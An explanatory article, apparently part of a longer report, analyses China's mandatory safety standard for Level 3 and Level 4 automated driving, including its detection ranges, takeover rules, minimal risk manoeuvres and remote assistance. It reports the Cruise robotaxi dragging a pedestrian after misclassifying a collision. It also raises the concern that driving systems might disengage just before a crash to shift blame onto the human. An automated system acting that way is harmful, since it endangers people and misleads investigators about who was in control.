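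Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters and chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, told Xinhua that the standard suits Chinese roads better than the UN's global regulation does, and gave the inclusion of electric bicycles in its test scenarios as an example. National product rules limit these bicycles to 25 km/h, fast enough to cross a 3.5 m traffic lane in half a second. A system trained only on pedal cyclists could easily misjudge an electric bicycle.

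### Danger, and crashes that the car cannot avoid

A situation is dangerous when a collision is likely unless somebody acts, such as when a car cuts in, a lorry sheds part of its load or a child runs into the road. The system must recognise the danger and try to prevent the collision or, if it can't, make it less severe. The February draft also requires the system to minimise overall risk, so swerving around a cardboard box into a motorcyclist would not meet the requirement.

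Braking too late to avoid a crash can still make it much less severe. Suppose a person steps out 20 m in front of a car doing 60 km/h. The car covers 8 m in the half second before it starts to brake. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², which is possible on a dry road, it hits the person at about 34 km/h, with a third of its original kinetic energy. Accounts of the Chinese drafts mention only the general duty to reduce severity, whereas the EU sets a minimum cut in impact speed.

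The approval draft requires manufacturers to publish instructions that explain, among other things, the system's control strategy when a collision is unavoidable, as Zhang reported. In most cars, that strategy will probably be to brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane. After a crash, an investigator can compare the car's behaviour with the published strategy.

The car must stop after a collision, and Sidley's account of the February draft mentions no exception like the one the 2024 standard gave manufacturers. Article 70 of the Road Traffic Safety Law similarly requires human drivers to stop at once and protect the scene. Under the approval draft, a system that detects a collision while active must also alert the people in the car, at least until the system has finished switching off or a user has acknowledged the alert.

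The rule works only if the car detects that it has hit something and correctly identifies what it hit. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a robotaxi run by the American company Cruise. The robotaxi also hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging the pedestrian about six metres. Moving out of traffic is normally safer, and the Chinese standard calls for it in other situations. But it can be the worst choice after a collision with a person, so the system has to identify what it has hit before it moves again.

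### Failures of the system or the vehicle

The system must detect its own faults as well as other people's mistakes. How it should respond to a fault depends on what still works. If one of several side cameras fails on a clear day, the car may be able to continue at a lower speed or without changing lanes. If the main computer fails, something else has to control the car until the driver takes over or the car stops.

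A Level 3 driver who has been reading needs at least a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 m in five seconds. Even at Level 3, therefore, a manufacturer can't rely on the driver as the only backup for the computer, the brakes or the steering. The car needs a second means of control that works until the driver takes over.

When a fault occurs, the car must neither carry on as if nothing had happened nor stop dead in a fast lane if it could have managed the fault. Sidley noted that the draft's validation tests include failure scenarios. Ordinary test driving produces few serious failures, so engineers have to cause them deliberately, for example by cutting the power to a sensor while the car is moving.

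### The end of the design operating conditions

A system with no faults can still reach conditions it was not designed for. It must detect when it is approaching them and, before its driving becomes unsafe, request a takeover at Level 3 or, where nobody takes over, perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The system can easily foresee some limits, such as the end of a mapped expressway. It gets much less warning of others, such as fog banks, sudden hail or a driver unfastening the seat belt.

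Bad weather degrades the sensors that have to detect it. In thick fog, a camera produces a clean grey image that can look like an empty road to the software. One remedy is for the system to check how far away it can detect things it knows should be there, such as lane markings and the car ahead. If that distance shrinks, the system can slow down or hand over control without identifying the cause.

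The proposed revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the National People's Congress published for comment in August 2026, also addresses the same limit. Article 96 of the draft would require manufacturers and importers to ensure that nobody can activate the system outside its operating conditions, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

### Level 3 on highways and urban expressways

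Appendix B covers motorway-type highways and urban expressways, where Level 3 is easiest to build because traffic moves in one direction and pedestrians and cyclists are rare. Some of the requirements are qualitative. For example, the car must stay in its lane and avoid crossing lane boundaries unnecessarily. Others are numerical, which is unusual for this standard. *GB/T 44721-2024* required only a detection range "compatible" with the operating conditions.

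The approval draft reportedly requires the system to detect what is ahead out to 50 m at speeds up to 60 km/h, and out to 130 m at 120 km/h, the highest speed limit on Chinese roads. It must also detect out to 9 m on each side. The draft limits sideways acceleration during a lane change to 1 m/s² and defines emergency braking as deceleration of more than 5 m/s². The final text may differ.

The forward distances make sense once one works out how far a car needs to stop. A car at speed *v* that waits *t* seconds and then brakes at a steady rate *a* travels

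*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

before it comes to rest. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² takes 111 m. If the system detects a stationary lorry at 130 m, it has 19 m to spare, which the car covers in less than 0.6 s. In that time the system has to decide that the lorry is real and in its lane, and get the brakes working. At 60 km/h braking takes only 28 m, so 22 m of the required 50 m remain, and the car needs 1.3 s to cover them.

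UN Regulation 157, the source of the appendix's lane-keeping rules, sets minimum forward detection ranges for speeds up to 130 km/h. The minimum is 46 m at 60 km/h, 60 m at 80, 90 m at 100, 130 m at 120 and 150 m at 130.

| | 60 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Forward range, Chinese approval draft | 50 m | 130 m |
| Forward range, UN Regulation 157 | 46 m | 130 m |
| Braking distance at 5 m/s² | 28 m | 111 m |
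| Time left to react, Chinese draft | 1.3 s | 0.57 s |
| Time left to react, UN Regulation 157 | 1.1 s | 0.57 s |

The minimum range in the Chinese draft is 4 m longer than the UN's at 60 km/h and the same at 120 km/h. From 70 km/h upwards, every value in the UN table is within 3 m of the distance a car needs to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². Regulation 157 classes any harder braking as an emergency manoeuvre. A car with the minimum range that reacts in about half a second can therefore only just stop for a stationary obstacle without an emergency manoeuvre.

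Half a second is very short for a person but feasible for a machine. With the 0.1 s delay and 0.3 s brake build-up from the EU's cut-in formula, a car doing 120 km/h would stop in about 119 m. But a system that took a full second to respond and braked at only 5 m/s² would still be doing 43 km/h when it reached the lorry.

The car could brake harder. At 7.6 m/s², the rate that Regulation 157's simpler driver model uses, the braking distance from 120 km/h falls to 73 m and the time available to react rises to 1.7 s. The detection range therefore leaves a margin on a dry road, but that margin can disappear on a wet one. If the tyres can manage only 4 m/s², braking takes 139 m, and a car that detects the lorry at 130 m will hit it even if it starts braking instantly.

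According to Sidley, the appendix deals with this by tying the car's permitted speed to how far it can perceive and how hard it can brake. With 130 m of range, half a second's delay and 4 m/s² of braking, the highest safe speed is about 109 km/h. If dirt or spray cuts the range to 80 m on a dry road, with the same delay and 5 m/s² of braking, it is about 93 km/h. This rule is better than the two distances alone because it also applies when sensor or road conditions are worse than ideal.

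Detection distance also depends on the object. A lorry fills much of the lane, while a piece of tyre 20 cm high spans less than a tenth of a degree at 130 m. A system might detect every vehicle at 200 m but not detect the tyre until it is 60 m away. Debris of that size can throw a car off course or cause the next car to swerve.

Human drivers in China face a stricter rule in one respect. The regulations that implement the Road Traffic Safety Law limit them to 60 km/h on an expressway when fog, rain or snow reduces visibility to less than 200 m. An automated car must obey that limit too. In clear weather, however, a system with the minimum detection range of 130 m could drive at 120 km/h, twice the speed allowed for a driver who can see that far in fog. The two distances measure different things, since visibility describes the air and detection range describes a sensor and its software. But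 on a clear, straight road, an attentive person notices a stopped lorry from several hundred metres away and begins to slow well before coming within 130 m of it. A system that only just met the appendix's forward range would probably fall short of the standard's own benchmark here.

### Looking sideways and changing lanes

The reported sideways range of 9 m exceeds that of UN Regulation 157, which requires the system to cover the full width of the lane on either side. Lanes on Chinese expressways are usually 3.75 m wide, so 9 m from the side of a car in the middle of its lane covers all of the next two lanes. The second lane matters when a car moves from the right lane to the middle while another moves into the same gap from the left. A system that covered only the middle lane would detect the other car late.

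The limit on sideways acceleration makes lane changes slow and easy for others to predict. Moving 3.75 m sideways at no more than 1 m/s² takes at least 3.9 s, even if the car accelerates at the limit for the first half and slows at the limit for the second. A smoother movement takes nearly 5 s. At 120 km/h, the car travels between 130 and 160 m during the lane change.

An ordinary lane change therefore cannot avoid a stationary lorry that the system first detects at 130 m, because the car would reach the lorry before it finished moving over. The car has to brake first. Under the lane-change limit, a manufacturer that wants its car to steer smoothly around a stationary vehicle at full speed needs sensors that reach well beyond the minimum forward range.

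Because the lane change is slow, the system must also see behind the car. Suppose the car is doing 100 km/h and another is approaching at 120 km/h in the lane it wants to enter. During a five-second lane change, the second car gains about 28 m, so if it started 30 m back, it would end up only about 2 m behind. The system has to estimate the closing speed before it begins the lane change, and wait if the gap is too small.

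The Chinese limit of 1 m/s² makes sense only if it excludes the sideways acceleration caused by a bend in the road. A car following a curve with a radius of 1,000 m at 120 km/h already has a sideways acceleration of 1.1 m/s², so the limit, taken literally, would forbid lane changes there at that speed. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, uses the same figure for assisted lane changes and counts only the acceleration that the manoeuvre adds to that of the bend.

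### Why the standard names no sensor

According to Ian (2026), in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, the approval draft specifies no sensor hardware, and a car with only cameras can win approval if it passes the required validation. The article rebuts a claim that spread online in June 2026, while the draft was open for comment. The claim was that Level 3 cars would need both cameras and radar, and that Level 4 cars would also need lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, which would have made camera-only cars illegal.

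Yu Tao, a vice president of the carmaker XPeng, had publicly rejected the claim on 20 June, pointing out that the text did not mention lidar. XPeng had an interest in the matter, having dropped lidar from recent models in favour of cameras. But anyone could check Yu's statement against the published draft, and accounts of the final standard agree with it. Bork's *New Standard for Autonomous Driving* also reports that the standard mandates no specific type of sensor.

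Yu described the standard as results-oriented, meaning it sets the level of safety and leaves the engineering to manufacturers. A rule that required lidar would not ensure safety, because a manufacturer could comply with a bad sensor or with software that discards what the sensor detects. Sensors also change faster than standards, so a hardware list from 2026 could still bind manufacturers in 2031, after better or cheaper devices had made it obsolete.

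One advantage of a hardware rule is that an inspector can check it in a minute. To test detection performance, a laboratory has to choose the objects, light and weather, and those choices can change the result. A camera may detect a dark car at 130 m at noon but miss it at that distance at night. The test conditions could therefore matter as much to manufacturers as the detection distance.

The standard may also favour some sensors in practice without naming them. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, reads it as favouring a combination of sensor types over cameras alone, because of its strict requirements for fault tolerance and detection range. The fault tolerance argument is more persuasive, because low sun can dazzle several cameras at once but doesn't affect radar, so adding a radar to three cameras helps more than adding a fourth camera. Range is less decisive, since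 good cameras can see much further than 130 m in daylight, though they are worse than lidar at measuring distance and working at night.

Even so, the standard does not ban cameras. A manufacturer can add more sensors, or it can exclude from the design operating conditions the weather and light in which its cameras perform badly, such as low sun, though customers may decide that a car with those limits is not worth the money. In either case, the car must be able to detect when it has reached the limit of its operating conditions.

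Maps can also help by showing a bend beyond the range of the cameras, but they can't show a lorry that broke down there two minutes ago. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the November 2026 revision of the UN's guidance document expressly allows a system to combine sensor inputs with contextual information, such as map data, in real time as it drives. The UN document does not govern Chinese approvals.

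GB 1589-2026, a separate Chinese standard on vehicle dimensions and weights, accommodates protruding equipment such as radars, cameras and antennas but does not require it. It takes effect on the same day as the automated driving standard.

### Level 3 on other roads

Zhang reported that under the approval draft, a Level 3 car must at least be able to cruise in its lane, change lanes and get through junctions other than roundabouts. The junction requirement matters away from highways and expressways, since a function that works only on expressways has no ordinary junctions to cross. On these other roads, the system also meets traffic lights, oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

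Under the draft's minimum, a system that cannot handle junctions cannot offer Level 3 on city streets. Carmakers might otherwise be tempted to sell an expressway function that also runs on city streets and asks the driver to take over at every junction. In a dense city, that might mean a request every few hundred metres. The driver would have to keep watching for the next request, with little chance to do anything else, and would have to take over where traffic is most complicated.

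Roundabouts are a sensible exception because a car entering one has to judge gaps in moving traffic, often across more than one lane, without a traffic signal. A manufacturer may still design its system to use them, or it can treat each roundabout as the end of the operating conditions and plan a handover before it.

The list does not include moving partly or wholly into the next lane to get around an obstacle, which the draft requires at Level 4. Delivery vans often block lanes on Chinese city streets. A Level 3 car behind one may change lanes if another lane in its direction is free. On a narrow street where it could pass only by crossing the centre line, it may stop and prompt its driver to take over.

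## Handing control back to the driver, and stopping when nobody takes over

A Level 3 system works only under set conditions, so on most trips the driver has to take back control at least once. The handover rules apply even before the system is switched on, because a driver who hasn't learned what a takeover request looks like may not recognise one.

### Before the system switches on

A commuter joins an urban expressway. The automated driving system shows that it is ready once its design operating conditions are met, which include a belted driver and no detected system fault. The commuter then switches it on.

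According to the ministry's announcement, the final standard requires the system to activate and exit safely, and regulates the signals that show whether it is ready, active or switching off. Mistaking "ready" for "active" is especially dangerous. If a driver presses the button too lightly, doesn't notice that the system is only ready, and picks up a phone, nobody is driving the car, which at 120 km/h travels 100 m in three seconds.

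People outside the car may also get a signal. In October 2026 the ministry consulted on a revised lighting standard that proposes blue-green lamps for vehicles with Level 3 or higher systems, with requirements tied to activation, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A police officer who saw a driver reading at the wheel could then tell whether the car was driving itself.

The electric-vehicle site EVMagz reported that the February draft required manufacturers to show that users had received training or instruction before first activating the system. The approval draft reportedly makes the system check that users have been trained or instructed at every restart, and ask for a new confirmation after 30 days or a software update. The update rule makes sense because a new version may hand back control in places where the old one kept driving.

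The check is reliable only if the car correctly identifies who is driving. If it relies on the owner's account, it won't detect that the owner's brother has borrowed the car. If the confirmation is a box on a screen, many people will soon tick it without reading. A practice takeover on a quiet road would be better evidence that a driver knows what to do.

### What manufacturers must tell users

Manufacturers must explain the system's level of automation, capabilities, limitations and control strategies, and when the user's role changes. The last item probably matters most to the commuter, who needs to know that reading is allowed on the expressway but sleeping is not, and that neither is allowed after the exit.

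English accounts differ from the Chinese announcement on where this information must appear. SESEC wrote that manufacturers must disclose it through dashboards, websites and other channels in addition to the owner's manual. The ministry wrote in Chinese that manufacturers "may also" use websites and in-car displays. Under that wording, manufacturers must provide the information, but the channels beyond the manual look optional. That would be a weak rule, because few people read all of a car manual, and someone who borrows or rents the car may never open it.

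Manufacturers must also use the official names for the levels, according to *自动驾驶L3/L4 强制国标落地* (2026), an article by the Chinese motoring commentator 芝能汽车. That rules out made-up names such as "L2.999", which suggest that a driver-assistance system is almost self-driving.

Article 102 of the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would add to these duties by requiring manufacturers and importers, or companies acting for them, to train the owners and managers of automated vehicles. These businesses would also have to supply understandable manuals and videos on normal driving and emergencies, and describe the design operating conditions truthfully. The training duty doesn't mention other drivers, so the system's own check would still matter for anyone who borrows the car.

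### Watching whether the driver could take over

While a Level 3 system is driving, it must keep checking that the driver could take over. Sun Hang, the standard's drafter, told Xinhua that the system must monitor whether the driver is in the seat and wearing the belt. It must also judge the driver's condition from at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, in cycles of no more than 30 seconds. 电子技术应用ChinaAET's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标！* (2026), which appeared after the final text became public, also lists belt use, presence in the seat and ability to drive.

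The system can easily check whether the driver is seated and belted, but alertness is much harder to check. Sunglasses can hide the eyes from a camera. A driver reading a phone in their lap has a lowered head and eyelids that look almost shut from the dashboard. Reading is one of the things people buy Level 3 to do, so a system that treated every lowered head as a sign of sleep would keep interrupting them.

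Using two indicators helps, but how much depends on how the manufacturer combines them. Suppose each indicator misses 10 percent of sleeping drivers and wrongly flags 5 percent of awake drivers, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for deciding that the driver is not ready | Sleeping drivers missed | Awake drivers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two indicators is enough | 1% | 9.75% |
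| Both indicators must agree | 19% | 0.25% |

A manufacturer that wants few complaints will prefer the last rule, which misses almost one in five sleeping drivers. UN Regulation 157 effectively requires the middle rule. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two criteria have each shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. The Chinese requirement also uses two indicators and 30 seconds, but as Sun described it, it does not specify how the indicators combine.

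If the commuter falls asleep just after a check, the car may travel for 30 seconds, or a kilometre at 120 km/h, before the system has to detect it. This is not a problem while the system is driving normally. The risk is that a serious fault occurs in the same 30 seconds, which should be rare if the manufacturer has built the car well.

The system's design operating conditions include the state of the people in the car, so they no longer hold when the system detects that the driver is not ready. The system must then get the driver's attention and request a takeover. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, the system first gives a distinctive warning, then requests a takeover if the driver has not responded after 15 seconds.

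The monitoring cannot show whether the driver understands the traffic. A driver who is upright, belted and awake but absorbed in a film would pass every check without knowing that a lorry is alongside.

### The takeover request

As the car nears the commuter's exit, the system issues a takeover request. On highways and urban expressways, according to 芝能汽车, the alert must escalate within four seconds, for example from a symbol on the instrument panel to sound and vibration. The request must last at least ten seconds before a minimal risk manoeuvre ends it. Both figures come from Appendix B, possibly as it stood in the approval draft, since the article was published before the final text and cites the draft elsewhere.

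At 120 km/h the car covers 133 m in four seconds and 333 m in ten. The system has to keep driving throughout, because a driver who is reading may not see a symbol on the instrument panel and would learn of the request only when the sound started. The escalation may start no later than four seconds after the request, so a manufacturer can avoid the delay by using sound from the beginning.

The sensible reading of the ten seconds is that the manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the request, as in Regulation 157. If the ten seconds also included the stop, the driver would have less than two seconds to respond, because stopping from 120 km/h takes 8.3 seconds at 4 m/s², reportedly the hardest braking the manoeuvre allows. With the ten-second wait, a car travelling at 120 km/h that has to stop before its operating conditions end must make the request at least 472 m ahead, which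 allows 333 m for the wait and 139 m for the braking. It needs more room if it also has to change lanes.

The ten-second figure is a technical requirement for the car. It is the shortest time the system must allow the driver to take over, and when it runs out the system still has to stop the vehicle safely. Commentators have also read it as a deadline for the driver. Ji Xuehong, an industry researcher at North China University of Technology, told 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) that drivers who don't take over within ten seconds are responsible for what follows, but the standard sets no rule on who pays for a crash.

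A takeover request is also useless against most sudden hazards. With the draft's minimum detection range of 130 m, a car travelling at 120 km/h reaches a stationary lorry 3.9 seconds after detecting it. By then, the driver's only warning might have been a symbol on the instrument panel, so the system must respond to the lorry without relying on the driver.

The car can make the takeover easier. According to Code of China's translation, the 2024 standard required the system, while active, to check that the wipers, lights and demister were in a suitable condition for human driving. Radar can work behind a fogged windscreen, but the driver needs to see through it and shouldn't have to spend the first seconds of manual driving looking for the demister button.

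Waiting ten seconds for a driver would make little sense after some failures, such as when the car can no longer detect the road. 芝能汽车 reported that if a sensor breaks, the car loses track of its position or the main computer fails, the system must raise the alarm and start bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk state on its own. Regulation 157 also allows the manoeuvre to start immediately after a severe failure.

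### How long drivers really take

Experiments suggest that most awake drivers, but not all, can take the wheel within ten seconds, and that driving well again takes much longer.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers took to resume control when they were under no time pressure. The 26 drivers used a simulator in which the car drove itself and occasionally prompted them to take over. The median takeover took 4.6 seconds when they were watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. Times while reading ranged from 3.2 to 21 seconds, and one takeover by a driver who was watching the road took almost 26.

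Those medians are well below ten seconds, but a rough fit to the readers' median and range suggests that about one in ten of their takeovers would exceed the limit. A reader who misses the symbol on the instrument panel and reacts only to the sound four seconds later has only six seconds left, and about half of the readers' takeovers took longer than that.

Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent. In the earlier experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, most of them on urgent situations, people responded after about three seconds on average. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and also found shorter times in more urgent situations. People responded faster to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone. The finding on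 sound and vibration supports the rule on escalation and suggests that four seconds is a generous allowance for a symbol alone.

However, a faster response can mean a worse takeover. In *Take over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues interrupted drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally took over less well. A loud enough alarm can get drivers' hands onto the wheel within three seconds, but they may not have time to look in the mirrors.

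Steering takes longest to recover. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 1.1 km in 40 seconds. A commuter who takes over just before a curving exit ramp will therefore reach the curve before their steering has recovered. For a planned takeover, where the exit is already on the system's map, the manufacturer has good reason to make the request a kilometre or two ahead and treat ten seconds as the minimum.

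These results come from simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody and participants know they will be tested. Real danger might make people respond faster. But a commuter who has used the system for months without trouble may expect a request far less than a volunteer in a simulator does, and none of these experiments covers a driver who has dozed off unnoticed. Even so, the results are enough to show that drivers won't always respond in time. If 100,000 cars each made two requests a day and drivers missed only 1 percent of them, cars would have to stop by themselves 2,000 times a day.

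### When a takeover counts

During a takeover request, Regulation 157 requires the driver both to take hold of the wheel and to be attentive before the system switches off. The system judges attentiveness from signs such as where the driver is looking. Switching off at the first touch could leave nobody driving, because a sleeping driver can slump against the wheel or a knee can knock it.

The opposite problem arises when a driver acts deliberately but wrongly. Woken by the alarm, the commuter might swerve towards a car in the next lane. The 2024 standard required the system to respond promptly to effective user actions, but let it suspend or suppress the response if the action posed a critical collision risk. The manufacturer had to define clearly when this could happen. The exception is sensible for a startled jerk of the wheel, but harder to defend when the driver is steering to avoid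 something the sensors have not detected, such as a load about to fall from a lorry.

Some critics of driver assistance fear that a system could switch off just before a crash, making it look as if the human was driving. In 2022 the American road safety agency examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact, which was too late to help the driver. That doesn't show that anyone designed it to avoid blame, since a system may switch off when it detects a situation it cannot handle.

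The Chinese rules leave a Level 3 system little room to stop driving just before a crash. It may request a takeover one second before an impact, but it has to keep braking or steering until the driver has taken over or the car has stopped. Simply switching off would also violate the requirement that the system exit safely. A separate mandatory standard requires a data recorder, which can help investigators establish whether the system was on.

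The remaining hard case is a takeover that comes too late for any human to prevent the crash. If the commuter looks up and grabs the wheel half a second before impact, both of Regulation 157's conditions might be met, and the record could show a human driver at the moment of the crash. Investigators also need to look at the preceding seconds. American reporting rules account for this by covering crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

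### The minimal risk manoeuvre

If the commuter doesn't respond to a takeover request, the system stops the car. This is the usual trigger, but it also does so after a severe failure or when the driver can't respond, for instance because they have had a stroke or passed out.

On an expressway, the system might switch on the hazard lights ten seconds after the request and begin to slow down at no more than 4 m/s². This limit is below the draft's threshold for emergency braking and gives the traffic behind a better chance to react. The car would move over lane by lane, stop at the side of the road and stay there. According to EVMagz, the February draft required the car to keep warning the people inside by sound, light or vibration until it reached a safe state.

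Changing lanes is the most difficult part. From the left lane of a three-lane road, the car has to move sideways three times to reach the hard shoulder. Each move takes about five seconds under the draft's limit on sideways acceleration. If the car first slows to 60 km/h, a vehicle approaching from behind at 120 km/h gains 83 m on it during a single lane change. A system that brakes early must therefore detect traffic further behind it, while one that keeps its speed needs enough working sensors and computing power to drive for another 15 seconds or more after the failure.

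*China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* observed of the February draft that this ability brings Level 3 closer to Level 4. It also raises the cost, because a car that has to cross two lanes of traffic after its main computer fails needs a backup system that can detect traffic beside and behind it. A simple backup computer and a forward sensor would be enough if the car only had to brake in its lane.

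Accounts differ on how strict the duty to pull over is. Ji told 经济参考报 that the standard requires the car to pull over and not stop in the middle of the road. Sun described stopping at the roadside as the goal of the manoeuvre, and 芝能汽车 wrote that the car pulls over if it can change lanes. The less strict reading is more plausible, because pulling over is not always possible or safe. Many tunnels and bridges have no hard shoulder, dense traffic may leave no gap, and a car with damaged steering should not try to cross two lanes. But a condition such as "if it can" gives manufacturers an excuse for stopping in the lane. How often the car reaches the roadside will depend largely on how difficult the testing laboratories make the scenarios.

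Stopping in a live lane can be more dangerous than the problem that caused the stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) calls for rethinking minimal risk conditions to give more weight to interaction between automated vehicles and people. After a breakdown on an expressway, Chinese traffic law requires someone to place a warning sign at least 150 m behind the car, and the occupants must move to the shoulder or the emergency lane and call the police. An unconscious driver can't do any of this, so the hazard lights may be the only warning to approaching traffic until help arrives, and drivers coming around a bend or over a crest may see them too late.

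### What changes at Level 4

Only Level 3 systems have to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, because a Level 4 system doesn't rely on a human to do so. The rules on safe activation and exit and on informing users apply to both levels.

In a minimal risk manoeuvre, a Level 3 car should stop at the side of the road, clear of traffic. A Level 4 vehicle should reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, which Sun called the higher requirement.

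The difference comes from who is on board. A Level 3 driver who wakes up on the hard shoulder can usually drive away. Robotaxi passengers can't, so they may have to get out or wait for someone to fetch them, perhaps at night or with small children. The hard shoulder is a poor place to do either because it is narrow and beside fast traffic, but a lay-by or a side street would do. To reach one, the vehicle may have to drive much further with a fault, so it needs more backup equipment and a way to determine when continuing has become riskier than stopping.

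After a vehicle reaches a safe place, its passengers still need to get home and the vehicle still needs to be cleared away. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, give operators 15 minutes to send staff to a driverless vehicle that can't move, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

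## Level 4 vehicles and the limits on remote assistance

A Level 4 vehicle may have nobody on board who can drive, so the system must handle situations that a Level 3 car could hand over to its driver. Appendix C sets out the extra requirements, which in the February draft covered path planning, the dynamic driving task and detection, according to Sidley. The more specific rules on manoeuvres, passengers and switching off come from the June approval draft, and the final text may differ.

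### Getting out of a blocked street

The approval draft reportedly requires a Level 4 system to be able to make detours, reverse and turn round. A robotaxi that finds a broken-down van in its lane on a narrow street, for example, would need these manoeuvres to get past the van or leave the way it came.

To pass the van, the robotaxi has to use the oncoming lane. If it needs 25 m to pull out, pass and return, the manoeuvre takes 4.5 s at 20 km/h, during which a car coming the other way at 50 km/h travels about 63 m. The robotaxi therefore needs to see that the oncoming lane is clear for nearly 90 m before it starts, which it may not be able to do from directly behind a tall van. Like a human driver, it may have to edge out to look, and abandon the manoeuvre if something is coming.

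Reversing needs good detection close to the vehicle, where a small child or a low bollard can be hidden from roof sensors. Turning round in a narrow street is even harder, because the vehicle blocks both lanes while it moves back and forth.

The system must also cope with temporary changes to the road. When cones at roadworks lead traffic across a solid line and into a lane that the map shows as running the other way, the system has to follow the cones instead of the map and road markings.

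EVMagz reported that the February draft requires Level 4 vehicles to give way to police, fire and other emergency vehicles, and to be able to communicate with law enforcement. An empty robotaxi has no driver whom an officer can ask to move, so the officer needs another way to get a message to the vehicle or its operator.

Switching off the system is simpler at Level 4 than at Level 3. If a vehicle offers no manual driving, the system may reportedly exit only at a standstill, because otherwise nobody would be in control of a moving vehicle. When a passenger in such a vehicle presses a stop button, the system has to keep driving until the vehicle has stopped.

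### Braking with passengers on their feet

Driverless minibuses may carry standing passengers, and hard braking can throw them to the floor. The approval draft reportedly limits deceleration to 2.4 m/s² when people are standing, the same figure the EU regulation uses for standing or unbelted occupants.

A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) needs about 26 m to stop if it brakes at 2.4 m/s², and about 12 m at 5 m/s², the draft's threshold for emergency braking at Level 3. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of the minibus and the system takes half a second to start braking. The minibus stops 2 m short of the pedestrian if it brakes at 5 m/s², but hits them at about 26 km/h if it brakes at 2.4 m/s².

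A limit with no exception for emergencies would therefore conflict with the system's general duties to avoid collisions, minimise overall risk and make any crash less severe. The sensible reading is that 2.4 m/s² applies to braking the system can plan, and that it may brake harder when gentle braking would cause a worse injury than a fall. It would still be difficult to judge which obstacles justify braking hard. A pedestrian clearly does, but braking hard for a plastic bag could needlessly break an elderly passenger's hip.

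The better solution is to drive slowly enough that hard braking is needed less often. At 31 km/h, the same minibus could stop within the 20 m at 2.4 m/s², even with the half-second delay. A manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to make a vehicle with standing passengers pass parked cars and crowded pavements more slowly than a robotaxi with belted passengers would.

### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

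BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, an international standard for Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes, separates remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving. Staff in robotaxi control rooms may do any of the three, though the public often assumes that they drive the cars.

| | What the person does | Who performs the dynamic driving task |
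|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Notices that the robotaxi has stood behind the van for three minutes | The system |
| Remote assistance | Tells the system that the van has broken down and suggests passing it on the left | The system |
| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes from a desk | The person |

Remote assistance and remote driving can be hard to tell apart. An assistant might answer a yes-or-no question, or might draw a path on a screen for the vehicle to follow. One useful test is how the vehicle responds to wrong advice. If the assistant says the oncoming lane is clear and a motorcycle appears, a system that is still driving will wait, whereas a vehicle that pulls out anyway was effectively being driven by the assistant.

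The final text of China's standard covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. Sidley describes the February draft as allowing remote assistance in situations the system cannot handle, such as collisions, malfunctions and passenger requests. According to Ian, the approval draft does not let a Level 4 system rely on remote assistance to perform the dynamic driving task.

The main reason for these limits is the connection between the vehicle and the control room. If pictures and commands together take 0.3 s to travel, a vehicle at 40 km/h moves 3.3 m during that delay, in addition to the distance it covers while the remote person reacts. If the picture freezes for two seconds, the vehicle moves 22 m. Mobile networks have such gaps, especially in tunnels and crowded places. The remote person also sees only what the cameras transmit and can't feel the road or hear much of the traffic.

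A second reason concerns approval. A laboratory tests the vehicle, so its results mean little if safety depends on how many people the operator has on shift and how tired they are. A system that needed a person to save it from ordinary hazards would be closer to Level 3 with a remote driver.

A remote assistant may deal with one vehicle in a flooded underpass and, a minute later, another at a school gate, with a few seconds to understand each scene. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, a draft specification on human remote support, models the capabilities and limits of people doing this work and sets out principles for handing over tasks, perceiving the scene and managing passengers. It covers remote monitors and assistants but not remote drivers.

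### When the connection fails

Sidley reports that the draft also sets requirements for monitoring communications and managing the exchange of information with remote assistants. Monitoring matters because a vehicle that has received no reply must determine whether the assistant is still considering its request or never received it.

The ban on relying on remote assistance determines what a robotaxi must do when it loses its connection. If the connection drops during normal driving, the system can keep going because it does not need the connection to drive, though an operator might have the vehicle finish the trip and take no more passengers. If it drops while the vehicle is waiting for help with something it cannot resolve, the system has to act as though no help will come and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which at Level 4 should end with the vehicle stopped where it does not obstruct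 traffic.

The robotaxi behind the van is in the worst position, since it has already stopped in a lane. It could reverse out of the street if the road behind is clear, but with another car close behind, it may have no safe move, and someone will have to fetch it.

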